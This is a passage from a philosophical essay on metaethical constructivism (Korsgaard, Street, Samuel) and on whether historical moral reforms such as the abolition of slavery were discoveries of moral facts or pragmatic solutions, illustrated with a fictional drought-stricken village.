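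Korsgaard says that realism and expressivism are "both true in their way". An outside observer can describe people's solutions to their problems, or can hear them as expressing what they value. But she thinks that only someone who faces the problem experiences the solution as binding, and that this is what philosophers should explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that constructivists reject the sharp boundary between metaethics and normative ethics on which this objection depends. Hussain and Shah anticipate this reply and argue that she cannot simply assume there is no such boundary, but must first show what is wrong with the theories that respect it.

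They are right that the phrase "solution to a practical problem" does not exclude moral facts. Korsgaard's stronger claim, that the answers to moral questions depend on correct procedures, would exclude them, and realists have to reject it. But a realist could accept everything she says about willing and still hold that there is an independent fact that people ought to will consistently. To show that this fact is unnecessary, she needs her derivation to explain all the authority that moral principles have. She therefore has a rival to realism only if the derivation works.

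### Agents and shmagents

In her later work, Korsgaard explains this authority through constitutive standards, which come from the nature of the thing they apply to. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and a structure that could never shelter anyone is not a house. Nobody needs a separate fact to show that houses ought to give shelter. Korsgaard argues that the principles of practical reason are constitutive standards of agency, and that people make themselves agents by following them. An agent must be effective, which requires taking the means to her ends, and she must govern herself, which requires acting on principles she can will as laws.

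If people have to follow a principle in order to act, however, it is hard to see how an action could violate it. A senior who kept water from his thirsty neighbours would not have acted wrongly, because he would not have acted. Korsgaard answers that an agent must at least be trying to follow the principles, but that someone who follows them badly still acts, just as a leaking house is still a house. This allows for wrong actions, but it is less clear that a senior who gives the juniors no thought is trying to respect them.

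David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in 2006. Even if Korsgaard has correctly described what it takes to be an agent, he asks why anyone should care about being one rather than a "shmagent", someone who does something very similar but without the aims that are constitutive of agency. A theatre carpenter who builds painted house fronts does not mind hearing that they are bad houses, because he was not trying to build houses. Likewise, if Korsgaard told a senior household that hoarding made it a defective agent, the household could reply that it was content to be a good shmagent. To answer, she seems to need a reason to be an agent that does not come from agency, and her theory does not allow for one.

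The usual reply is that agency, unlike building houses, is inescapable. The carpenter can stop building, but anyone who gives up one activity for another is still acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch later answered that being unable to leave an activity does not by itself give anyone a reason to meet its standards. A prisoner forced to play chess all day, for example, might have no reason to care whether he won.

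Defenders of Korsgaard's approach, such as David Velleman, argue that agency differs from chess. The prisoner can ask whether to care about chess because he has reasons unrelated to the game. But someone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already looking for a reason, which only agents do. She cannot ask for one from outside agency, so these philosophers conclude that Enoch's question is not a real question.

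This reply works for standards that people have to accept in order to ask for reasons at all. Taking the means to one's ends may be one of them, since it would be hard to understand a household that set out to get water but saw no point in going to the well. It is much less plausible that people must also value the juniors' humanity in order to ask for reasons. A senior household that hoards water can weigh reasons, make plans and carry them out as well as its neighbours do. If Korsgaard defines agency so that this household does not fully qualify, the household can do without full agency in her sense and go on living much as before. Luca Ferrero defends the claim that agency is inescapable, but he similarly thinks that the claim works best as a defence and cannot support a robust morality.

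Samuel reports that many philosophers have concluded from this debate that an account of agency modest enough for everyone to accept will not yield any substantive moral requirements. Most Kantians already deny that rationality alone can supply a complete set of duties, and Street's version of constructivism gives up the aim of reaching conclusions that bind everyone.

### Samuel on mutual recognition

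Samuel thinks critics who draw this conclusion have mistaken Korsgaard's aim. They suppose she wants the objectivity of realism without its strange facts, but on his reading she mainly wants to explain why morality has a grip on people. Reasons would be alien to us if they left us indifferent, had nothing to do with our deliberation, or lay beyond our power to discover. Samuel calls this problem normative alienation and thinks constructivists are right to solve it by explaining reasons through agency.

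But he argues that Korsgaard's solution risks a second problem, social alienation, because she explains morality by how each agent relates to herself. If someone promises herself that she will smile at strangers more often, and then passes one without smiling, she breaks her promise but does not wrong the stranger. Failing to keep a duty owed to another person, however, does wrong that person. If a senior has to share his water in order to be consistent with the value he places on himself, then he fails himself by keeping it, but the juniors would say that he has wronged them.

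Korsgaard is aware of this danger and makes a similar criticism of philosophers who try to derive morality from self-interest. Samuel doubts that she avoids it. If other people have authority over an agent only because the agent gives it to them, the agent may be able to take it back. Samuel compares the agent to a president who appoints an official to oversee him and can withdraw the official's authority whenever he dislikes an order.

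Samuel's proposal draws on the post-Kantians Fichte and Hegel, who thought that nobody can be an agent alone. Korsgaard holds that an agent is able to recognise other agents if there are any, but Samuel thinks being an agent already involves recognising actual people and being recognised by them. By recognition he means a way of treating someone, which need not include an explicit belief. In his example, people who recognise an object as holy handle it with care and feel anxious when someone else is rough with it, even if they never put into words what they think it is.

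Korsgaard begins with a single agent and tries to show that he must care about others. On Samuel's account, relations with others are part of what makes the senior an agent, so a constructivist does not have to derive the juniors' claims on him from his respect for himself. Samuel thinks that constructivists would face many of the same problems if they replaced Korsgaard's account of agency with this one and tried to derive the rest of morality from it. He thinks it more promising to treat mutual recognition as something that exists in, or develops into, particular forms of social life. What the households owe one another would then depend partly on how they live together, including who maintains the channels, who speaks at meetings and what help neighbours expect in a drought.

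Constructivists who take this path no longer have to derive a complete morality from the bare idea of an agent, but they may find it harder to criticise a whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about constructivists who follow Hegel: if reasons come from a society's practices, people may be unable to use those reasons to criticise the practices, or may come to treat the practices as beyond question. Defenders answer that practices are always open to correction, and that suffering helps people notice injustice. The village could see from the juniors' thirst that its code does not treat them as members whose needs count.

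The seniors could reply that the village has always recognised the juniors, but as households of lower rank. A critic would then have to explain why recognition must be between equals, and the customs of a village built on rank may not provide a reason. The hamlet's position is weaker still. If its people trade with the villagers or marry into their families, duties could develop from those relations. Otherwise, it is unclear what the village would owe them, whereas Korsgaard's argument, if it worked, would protect them simply because they are human.

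## Street on correctness relative to what an agent already values

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that truths about reasons depend on the standpoint of people who have to act. But she thinks that being an agent commits a person to very little, so what someone ought to do depends on what that person already values. She calls her view Humean constructivism, after David Hume.

### Withstanding scrutiny

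Street set out the view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). Suppose a woman judges that her neighbour's thirst is a reason for her to share her water. Her judgment is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other judgments about reasons, together with the non-normative facts, such as how much water the neighbour needs, whether or not she knows them. In *Two Essays on Constructivism* (2014), Sankaran says Street is committed to counting only the agent's own judgments, so other people's opinions matter only if the agent gives them weight.

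Many constructivists take some values for granted. Rawls, for example, assumes that citizens are free and equal and asks which principles of justice they would choose. Street calls this restricted constructivism, because it explains why some value judgments are correct by relying on others. In Street's own view, people can question any of their values, but only from the standpoint of their other values. LeBar, in *Aristotelian Constructivism*, thinks that even Kant does not allow every value to be questioned, since he starts by taking the value of a good will as given.

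In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) holds that a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from within that person's practical standpoint. A practical standpoint is the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be reasons for acting. Street proposes this account in place of the usual definition of constructivism as a view about procedures. A procedure such as a village meeting may help people work out what follows from a standpoint, but the standpoint determines whether their answer is correct.

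### What valuing involves

To explain how anything can follow from a person's values, Street asks what it takes to value something. Suppose someone says that she must get to Rome immediately, that a plane is the only way to get there, and that she has no reason to board one. Street thinks nobody could hold all three views at once in full awareness, though people often overlook what their goals require. Someone who seemed to do so would not really think she had to get to Rome. Street concludes that taking the means to one's ends is part of what valuing is, not an extra value that some people happen to lack.

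A traveller who needs a plane has a reason, given what she values, to board one even if she does not know she needs it. The same is true of people with very odd values. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, discuss the example of a woman who values counting blades of grass and so has a reason to use a calculator if it would help her count. They find Street's idea of what follows from a standpoint too informal and offer a theory of what "ought" means to make it more exact.

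Conflicts between values need a further rule. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, describes Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She does not know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. If every such judgment settled what she should do, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it. For Street, the deeper judgment determines what Beth should do. A judgment's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it lies to the centre of her other judgments. Presumably her judgment about living a long, healthy life is deeper, so she should leave the chili.

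### A householder corrects herself

Suppose Ines heads a senior household, and the junior households belong to her younger cousins. She thinks relatives who have some to spare should not leave other relatives short of what they need. She also thinks seniority entitles her household to 15 units of water. She has never noticed a conflict between these views because she believes 5 units are enough for a junior household.

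During the drought she helps a cousin carry water and learns that his household needs 8 units. Her own household also needs 8, and she has 15, so she can spare 7. Her commitment to her relatives now gives her a reason to give up some water, but she still thinks she should keep it all.

Street would ask which judgment is deeper. Ines would stand by her commitment to her relatives under great pressure, and it supports many of her other views, such as those on how to divide an inheritance and whom to take in after a fire. Her claim to 15 units supports little else, and she used to defend it by saying the juniors had enough. She therefore has reason to give up her claim to 15 units and support Revision B. She has no reason yet to prefer the equal shares of Revision A, because she wants to meet her relatives' needs and still thinks seniority deserves something.

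Ines has corrected an error. Her cousins needed 8 units before she found out, so her judgment that she should keep 15 was already false by her own standards. If a man lost all interest in his relatives after a fever, he would have new reasons, but his new values would not correct his old ones, because nothing he valued before the fever counted in favour of the change. Street can therefore distinguish correction from mere change without appealing to moral facts.

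Otto, who heads another senior household, learns the same fact about the juniors. He cares about his relatives, but much more about rank. He thinks the village would lose what makes it worth living in if seniors gave up their privileges, and most of his other views depend on this. The juniors' thirst may give him some reason to share, but his judgment that he should keep 15 units withstands scrutiny. Someone who cared deeply about every villager and not at all about outsiders might have most reason to support Revision D, which takes the hamlet's water. These people could all have the facts right and reason well.

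Ines's case is easy because one of her commitments is clearly deeper. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when an agent's judgments conflict, Street may have to say, implausibly, that the agent has no reason to choose any of the available options. A constructivist might answer that an evenly divided Ines would have some reason to share and some reason not to. That sounds more plausible, but it would not settle what she should do.

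### Whose values settle a person's reasons?

Street says she relies only on what counts as valuing something, and makes no assumptions about what is valuable or what anyone ought to do. *Applications in Metaethics* disputes this by considering judgments about other people. Suppose Otto thinks that Ines must plant barley this year, and that barley will grow only if she floods her lower field. It follows from Otto's judgments that Ines has a reason to flood the field. But nobody would conclude that she really has one, because Otto's judgments do not determine what Ines has reason to do. Street has to assume that Ines's own judgments do determine this in order to draw a true conclusion about her reasons from them.

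The handout makes the same objection to Street's rule for resolving conflicts. She replies that the question is about this particular agent's reasons, and that in an important sense a person should be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. But the claim that a person's identity determines her reasons is also an assumption about what she ought to do.

The objection seems right. A junior householder with 5 units could understand what valuing is and still deny that Otto's values settle what Otto ought to do. Street can defend her assumption as part of the best overall account of reasons, but people don't have to accept it just because they know what valuing is.

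### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, and his values fit together perfectly. By Street's standard, he has conclusive reason to torture people when he can and makes no mistake when he does.

Street accepts this result in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man would be irrational. Street asks what he would be like. If he stopped being indifferent at midnight, when Tuesday began, and bitterly regretted having arranged an agonising operation for that day, his earlier self would have to plot against his Tuesday self to make sure the operation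 went ahead. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Street considers two interpretations of the example but leaves out a third. Even so, her detailed discussion shows how strange a coherent eccentric might be, and people who feel sure that he is making a mistake may be picturing someone much more like themselves.

This also helps Street with the case of Caligula. A human torturer probably wants friends, loves somebody or hopes others will respect him, and his cruelty may well conflict with these values. If it does, Street can say that he is mistaken by his own standards. The coherent Caligula has no such values, but everyone else still has reason to stop him. People who care about his victims can call him cruel and lock him up without first finding a reason he would accept.

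Street cannot say that Caligula himself has a reason to stop. Many people would object that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong whatever the torturer thinks or feels, an intuition that Hopster describes in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017). They might add that the victims' pain is reason enough. LeBar presents the general difficulty as a dilemma in which a constructivist must either rely at some point on values that nobody has constructed or accept an objectionable form of relativism. He argues that his own constructivism, which draws on Aristotle, avoids both. Street accepts that reasons are relative to the agent and tries to show that people can live with this.

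Street's argument that realists must rely on luck also applies here. If having true values is like winning a lottery and Caligula lost, we probably lost too. A realist can reply that we expect a lottery ticket to lose because we know every ticket has the same chance, whereas we have no reason to think that every set of values is equally likely to be true. This is a good reply to the lottery comparison, but the realist then has to judge which values are more likely to be true, and Caligula would judge differently.

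### Kantian replies

Kantians deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity to a Mafioso, who cannot coherently justify his conduct by a universal principle. If that argument worked, Caligula would have to value his victims' humanity too.

Street (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, asks what Kantians mean when they claim that an agent must value humanity. They might mean that every agent has a reason to do so, whatever she values, but that assumes the kind of independent truth that constructivists reject. Or they might be explaining what an agent is, just as one might explain that being a parent requires having children. That explanation gives nobody a reason to have children, and Street thinks the Kantian one gives nobody a reason to value humanity. Someone who took nothing to be a reason would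 not be an agent, so he could not be a defective one.

A Kantian can answer with Street's own principle about means and ends, an approach that draws on the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Some means are necessary for any end. A person has to be alive to play chess or start a family, and even someone who intends to kill himself has to live long enough to do it. If having an end gives a person reason to take the necessary means, everyone who has any ends has reason to secure these general means. Such reasons would apply to every agent without depending on independent moral facts.

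This answer shows that Street overlooked a possibility. It gives Caligula a reason to protect his own life while he has ends to pursue, but Kantians would need another argument to show that he has to protect anyone else's, including his victims'. Korsgaard's derivation is also weakest at this step.

Street later moved somewhat closer to Kantians such as Korsgaard. In 2016 she argued that one conclusion about reasons follows from every possible practical standpoint. Her argument concerned the problem of loss, which faces anyone who becomes attached to something. But a single conclusion would still leave most of what people should do dependent on their particular values.

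### Shared human psychology

If nobody is a coherent Caligula, the differences between people's reasons may be smaller than the example suggests. According to Street, similarities in people's reasons ultimately depend on contingent similarities in their starting values and circumstances. She can explain why people everywhere share some values by appealing to the same evolutionary influences that she cites against realists.

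Hopster uses Street's theory to give an account of moral objectivity. On his account, to present a judgment as objective is to claim that it holds across different standpoints, rather than independently of all of them. He supports this with experiments in which researchers asked people whether at least one side in a disagreement had to be mistaken. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classified the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but only 15% of the responses treated it as having an objective answer. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. Hopster concludes that ordinary moral thought treats some moral questions as more objective than others, and that antirealists can explain this at least as well as realists.

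The experiments count against the claim that people ordinarily think of all moral questions as realists do. They help Street less with Caligula, because most people would probably insist that torturing people for fun is objectively wrong. The possibility of a creature for whom torture was not a mistake would conflict with that view even if no such creature ever existed.

People in the village with much the same psychology can still reach different verdicts. Ines and Otto both care about their relatives and about rank, but differ in which they care about more. An ordinary upbringing could produce either of them. Shared tendencies can also lead people to agree on something that outsiders would condemn. If the villagers all favour one another over strangers, they may all have reason to support Revision D. Human psychology probably excludes Caligula, but it allows many of the disagreements that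 make people want a standard.

People's agreement in values could also end. If later generations lost all sympathy for strangers, their reasons would change with their values. Street could say that we have reason to prevent this because we care about strangers now, but not that those later people would be mistaken, unless their other values gave them reason to care about strangers.

### A group with different values

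Street's standard concerns one agent's reasons, so it doesn't determine which code is correct for a village of twelve households as a whole. Suppose four of the six senior householders share Ines's values and the other two share Otto's. Ines and her allies have conclusive reason to support Revision B, and the juniors also have reason to support it, but Otto and his ally do not.

The four willing seniors could end the shortage by themselves. The junior households need another 18 units in total, so each of the four could give up 4.5 units and still have 10.5. Whether they should depends on whether they care enough about their relatives to make up for the two who refuse.

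The other households could also refuse to help Otto with his harvest until he gave up some water. He would then have a reason to comply, since he needs the harvest for his own ends. But this reason depends on the others' power over him. If Otto controlled the village's only well, he might have no such reason, even though the juniors would be just as thirsty.

Lenman, in *The That*, suggests a less coercive approach. People who do not believe in moral facts can still discuss how to organise their society in light of everyone's concerns. This discussion could give Otto reasons to compromise if he wants to live with his neighbours on terms they can accept. If he does not want that, and nothing else he values supports compromise, Street cannot say he is mistaken to stay away.

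The households might also treat their written code as a shared standpoint. Suppose its first clause states that no household should go thirsty while another has water to spare, and a later clause assigns 15 units to seniors and 5 to juniors. Once the villagers know that each household needs 8 units, they can use the first clause to criticise the later one, much as Ines used one of her values to criticise another. But Street measures the depth of a value partly by how strongly a person holds it, and that measure does not apply to a document, so the villagers would have to agree on another test, such as how many clauses depend on the one in question. Otto could accept the result only if he had reason to accept the code, and the code might not mention the people in the hamlet.

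## Do past moral reforms look like discoveries or solutions?

The drought village is fictional, so it cannot show how people actually revise their values. Realists and pragmatists both look for evidence in real reforms, especially the abolition of slavery and the extension of rights to women. They disagree about whether the people behind these reforms discovered moral facts or solved problems that the old values had caused or failed to address.

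### What each side should expect

If reformers discovered moral facts, they must have had some way of detecting them. Other people should have been able to do the same, so societies with little contact should tend to arrive at the same values. If reforms solve problems, they should follow changes in those problems or in people's ability to deal with them. Before a reform, we should find people complaining, learning new facts about who is suffering and why, or gaining enough power to make others listen.

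These expectations overlap. Societies with similar problems may find similar solutions without detecting any moral facts, and a realist can say that complaints and new facts help people see what was wrong all along. A realist could also accept that no reformer ever detected a moral fact, since facts can exist without anyone knowing them, but would then need another reason to think the reforms were corrections. The history of reform is therefore better evidence about whether moral facts have ever guided anyone than about whether they exist.

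### How Britain turned against slavery

The campaign against Britain's slave trade began in the late 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes this timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which he thinks created new political, moral and cultural values. Within a few years, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), local groups across the country were petitioning Parliament, and people of different classes and religions were boycotting sugar grown by slaves. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

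Complaints and political power clearly mattered. But most of the petitioners were not the ones suffering, and the boycotters gave up something they enjoyed for strangers. A pragmatist has to explain why they treated someone else's problem as their own.

Realists have difficulties too. John Newton captained slave ships before he became a clergyman. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He had seen the suffering up close, so if he could have detected that the trade was wrong, he needed more than the sight of it.

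The timing of abolition does not show that it was a solution rather than a discovery, because discoveries also depend on circumstances. Astronomers did not find Jupiter's four largest moons until they had telescopes. A realist can say that the American Revolution weakened some bias that had kept Britons from seeing the injustice of slavery.

Realists have a harder time explaining why a successful moral campaign against slavery arose independently only once. According to the charity 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown, people in many civilisations questioned slavery and slaves periodically fought it, but nobody mounted a lasting or successful moral campaign against it before the British did. The British campaign's influence then spread around the world. If people can detect that slavery is unjust, we might expect several societies to have done so independently and acted on it.

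The same record counts against a simple form of pragmatism, since slaves had objected to slavery for thousands of years without ending it. Complaints seem to lead to reform only when the people making them, or their allies, have enough power, as Kitcher accepts. But power can also help people impose bad rules, so a reform's success is not evidence that it was correct.

### Woolman and Wollstonecraft

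The American Quaker John Woolman was urging other Quakers to give up their slaves decades before the British campaign, so he looks more like a discoverer than most abolitionists do. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, reports Kitcher's view that Woolman felt uneasy about slavery and reflected on it in religious terms, but that the conversations he provoked among Quakers decided the matter. According to Kitcher, Woolman and the other innovators he studies used ordinary perception and reasoning, and there is no evidence that they gained access to new moral truths through special insight.

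A scientist can often explain how her instruments let her detect what she has discovered. Woolman could see that slaves were suffering, but he knew that many educated and pious people thought it did not matter morally. Even if he felt empathy for the slaves, Kitcher argues, the emotion "does not come with its progressive moral character clearly labeled", so Woolman had to engage with his opponents' arguments. For Kitcher, a reformer's empathy can start a new conversation about how to live together, but it cannot by itself show that the reformer is right.

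Kitcher also discusses Mary Wollstonecraft as an innovator. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), she argued that women often seemed less rational than men because they had received a worse education. People could test this claim by educating girls as seriously as boys. She also appealed to consistency, arguing that if men had rights because they could reason, women who could reason had them too. Her first argument depends on a fact about education, and the second on a moral premise that many of her opponents already accepted. Neither required her to detect a new kind of fact, although a realist will ask what made the shared premise true.

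Both reformers believed in God and would probably have said they were recognising a truth. Their confidence is weak evidence for realism, because defenders of slavery were confident too and could quote Exodus, which says a master should not be punished for beating a slave if the slave gets up after a day or two.

### Empathy as a way of detecting moral facts

Rottschaefer accepts most of Kitcher's history but thinks that empathy responds to moral facts. He begins with a dispute between Sturgeon, a naturalist, and Gilbert Harman about someone who sees youths burning a cat and immediately judges it wrong. Sturgeon holds that the wrongness of the act helps explain the judgment. Harman thinks the person's upbringing explains it without appeal to moral facts.

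Rottschaefer draws on research into how children learn moral rules. He imagines a girl, Sonia, who hits her baby brother for no good reason. Her mother could threaten her, withdraw affection, or point out how she is hurting him. Studies since the late 1950s suggest that pointing out the harm is the most effective way to get children to adopt a rule as their own, partly because it engages an ability to empathise that they have before any moral training. If so, the harm itself helps explain what Sonia learns.

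Woolman's unease may have worked in a similar way. On Rottschaefer's account, an ability that people already used to notice violence against free people also responded to violence against slaves. That response gave Woolman's community evidence to weigh, though it did not prove that slavery was wrong.

Kitcher replies that Rottschaefer has explained how a child like Sonia acquires her community's morality, but not how the community came to have it. Sonia could learn the local moral concepts whether or not they matched any moral facts. Realists therefore need a history of our moral practices like the one we can give for scientific instruments. People could check an early telescope by pointing it at a distant ship and waiting for the ship to arrive, and they later learned how lenses bend light. Kitcher says nobody has provided a comparable history for moral concepts, and that realists say too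 little about moral reality to explain how empathy could give us access to it.

Kitcher has the stronger argument here. The studies support the claim that children respond to harm, and harm is real whatever anyone thinks of it. But a slaveholder could see the harm and deny that it mattered morally. If Woolman discovered anything, he discovered that it did matter. The research on parenting cannot show how he could have discovered this, because Sonia's mother already believes that hurting a baby is wrong.

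Rottschaefer also argues that Kitcher's own account needs moral realism. Kitcher has to explain how people got from unease about slavery to a better moral code, and he too relies on empathy. If progress only meant that people's feelings and wishes came to agree, any shared preference could count as progress. Kitcher avoids this by treating moral problems as partly objective. Rottschaefer infers that a code's success does not depend on what people believe or want. His "modest" realism requires little more than this, since he takes moral values to be relations between human beings and what is good for them, which need not hold for every possible creature.

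This argument shows that Kitcher cannot treat progress as a matter of opinion. It does not make him a realist in the relevant sense, because he thinks people must still decide together how to respond to the problem. Rottschaefer, by contrast, thinks the situation already contains the value that a good response would bring about. Woolman's story supports neither account over the other, since both include the same suffering, unease and conversations.

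### Emancipation as an experiment

In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, summarised by the University of Bath, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explores how social movements can change norms by establishing new ways of living that vindicate their moral claims. Abolitionists could therefore support their case even after abolition, by helping to create a society that worked without slaves.

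In *The Quest for Free Labor*, another lecture from that year, Anderson (2014) treats emancipation as a series of experiments. Haiti, Jamaica (then a British colony) and the United States all had to replace slavery with some system of free labour, and they were testing a norm that people could interpret in different ways. A former slave might be free to choose between plantations but have no land of her own, or might be able to refuse plantation work altogether. Anderson argues that freed people's challenges to the terms of their labour were critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom. Like Dewey, she wants people to test moral principles in practice, and she adds that they are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help set up the experiments and interpret the results.

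Unlike the idea of discovery, her account explains why people had to learn by trying different arrangements after slavery ended. Someone could be certain that slavery was wrong and still not know who should own the land afterwards or how employers should treat workers.

The pragmatist account is less convincing as an explanation of why slavery was wrong. Parliament voted for emancipation before it could see how free labour would work in Jamaica, and an abolitionist could have gone on condemning slavery even if every sugar estate had failed. A pragmatist can answer that the experiments with free labour tested a common defence of slavery, that society could not manage without it. But a planter might judge the results by how much sugar the estates produced, and a freed woman by whether she could turn down an employer. Anderson has good reason to include the freed woman's judgment, since leaving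 it out would hide much of what the experiments showed, but the planter could still deny that it should count.

### Convergence on liberal values

Because any single reform may have local causes, Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues for realism from what he sees as a centuries-long, worldwide trend towards liberal values. By "liberal" he broadly means values that recognise people as moral equals, respect the dignity of individuals and oppose gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery.

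Huemer argues that biological evolution cannot explain changes this fast. The United States still had racial segregation laws in the 1960s, too recently for genetic change to explain why they ended. Saying that the culture changed doesn't explain why it changed in this direction. Explaining each reform separately, for example by saying that slavery suited farming economies better than industrial ones, would make it a coincidence that so many reforms went in the same direction.

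His own explanation is that liberal values are correct and people are gradually coming to see this. In any period, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. They tend to be reflective and influential, so they persuade others, and the next reformers start from a better position. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted this, they could more easily see that they should tolerate atheists too.

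This explanation does not require moral facts to cause anything. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to condemn and abolish it eventually. Critics of realism doubt that moral beliefs have this tendency. Huemer supports it by assuming that reason can reach some moral truths, much as it reaches mathematical truths, which do not cause anything either. The comparison shows that knowledge of facts without effects may be possible, but not that Locke or Woolman had it. They also could not settle a moral disagreement by checking a proof, as mathematicians can.

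The coincidence is also smaller than Huemer suggests. Hopster points out in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) that the reforms influenced one another. For example, campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights, and the end of colonial rule helped democracy to spread. Countries also copied, pressured and negotiated with each other. They adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations in 1948, after a war that had affected many of them. The British Navy spent decades suppressing the slave trade, so the end of the trade elsewhere was hardly an independent discovery.

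Hopster adds that people had disputed the morality of slavery long before abolitionists succeeded. He cites research by Nigel Pleasants suggesting that abolitionists succeeded once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. This explains the timing better than a new insight into the injustice of slavery would. Hopster also gives reasoning a role, because people who claim a right for themselves struggle to deny it to others unless they can name a relevant difference. He admits that a demand for consistency can also lead people to exclude more groups, so something else has to explain why they so often included more.

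Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, suggests that moral reforms result from self-interest and empathy. People dislike being abused, so they demand better treatment when they have enough influence, and their success encourages other groups to do the same. People also find it easier to empathise with others as societies become safer and richer. Cofnas uses both causes to explain why the position of women improved. Men long ignored women's wishes because they had the power to do so, but most men cared about some women, which made them more willing to listen when women demanded equality.

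Cofnas argues that the American colonists fought for their own freedom and declared all men equal while leaving out their slaves. If they had recognised a truth about equality, it is odd that they missed its most obvious application. Huemer could answer that bias often lets people see only part of the truth, as it did with Locke. Cofnas's explanation is simpler because it needs only the colonists' interest in their own freedom.

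Cofnas also questions whether the trend has been steady. Citing studies of modern nomadic hunter-gatherers, he argues that early human groups were strongly egalitarian, at least among men, and that steep hierarchies returned after people settled and began to farm. If he is right, the modern trend is partly a return to older values rather than steady progress away from early mistakes. However, those groups were often brutal to outsiders, so they were liberal only among themselves.

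Modern societies still treat outsiders differently. The American government spends less than 1% of its budget on foreign aid, yet in a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57% of likely voters thought it spent too much and only 6% too little. Self-interest explains this easily, since people in other countries cannot vote in American elections. Huemer can call it a bias that people have yet to overcome. But self-interest does not explain why people have become more concerned about animals, which cannot demand anything. Cofnas has to explain that concern by empathy, and he uses an evolutionary argument like Street's against realists who treat empathy as a guide to moral truth.

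Cofnas concludes that convergence alone supports neither realism nor antirealism, which seems right. Ordinary causes can explain most of the trend, so Huemer has not shown that moral truth is the best explanation of it. But a realist with other grounds for believing in moral facts can accept the same causes and say they helped people see those facts.

### Cases chosen by present values

All these philosophers discuss much the same reforms, which they chose because they now look like progress. Hopster accepts that the liberal trend partly reflects selection bias and a Western perspective. If the village taught its junior households to accept 5 units of water under Revision C, its historians might one day list this acceptance among the village's moral advances and point out how far opinions had converged.

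Reforms that people now condemn rarely appear on the list. In the early twentieth century, scientists, doctors and politicians promoted forced sterilisation as an enlightened policy, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing it. These reformers were educated and influential, as Huemer expects reformers to be, and they also claimed to be solving a social problem.

Huemer can describe forced sterilisation as a temporary departure from the liberal trend. Kitcher, who counts a change as progress only if ethics performs its functions better, can say that the policy ignored the wishes of its victims. These are good reasons to condemn it, but each philosopher would be using his own standard to decide which reforms count as progress, so neither could then use those reforms as independent evidence for his standard.

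Despite this problem, the evidence about boycotts, wage labour and the American Revolution still helps to explain why British opinion turned against slavery. We can ask this without first deciding whether it should have. But the evidence cannot show that the causes of a reform also made it correct.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

A fairer study would cover every major change in a society's moral code over a chosen period, including failed reforms and reversals. Researchers could record whether each change followed complaints, new knowledge or a shift in power. If they found the same causes behind abolition and forced sterilisation, neither realists nor pragmatists could treat those causes as a sign that a reform was correct.

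The strongest evidence for realism would come from societies that independently adopted the same moral rule. Societies with similar economies may do so because the rule solves the same problem. Shared problems would be a less convincing explanation if societies with little contact and very different economies kept adopting the rule, even against the interests of the people in power. Abolition doesn't provide such evidence, because the successful campaign against slavery began in one place.

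Hopster's explanation could also be tested. If economic change was essential to abolition, opposition to slavery should weaken where forced labour again becomes more profitable than wage labour. If opposition stayed strong for generations in such places, economic conditions would explain less than he thinks. Upbringing might still explain the continued opposition, so realists would need further evidence that people were responding to a moral fact.

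Huemer's account could be tested on individual reformers. If some people are better than others at seeing moral truths, reformers who were ahead of their time on one issue should often have been ahead on others, even where they had no personal contact with the victims. Locke does not fit this pattern, since he argued for religious toleration but invested in a company that traded in slaves. In a larger study, researchers would have to decide which views were "ahead", and they might favour their own. They could instead classify views as "ahead" if they later became popular, but this would test whether reformers anticipated public opinion, which can be wrong.

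## Can problems be identified and solutions ranked without moral assumptions?

Anyone who describes the abolition of slavery as a solution has already decided that slavery was a problem. A Jamaican planter in the 1830s might have replied that the real problem was how to keep the sugar estates supplied with workers. Pragmatists therefore need to identify the problem and the best solution without relying on the moral views they are testing. In 2012 the journal *Analyse & Kritik* published essays on Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* with his replies, and much of the exchange was about whether he can do this.

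### What frustrates almost everyone

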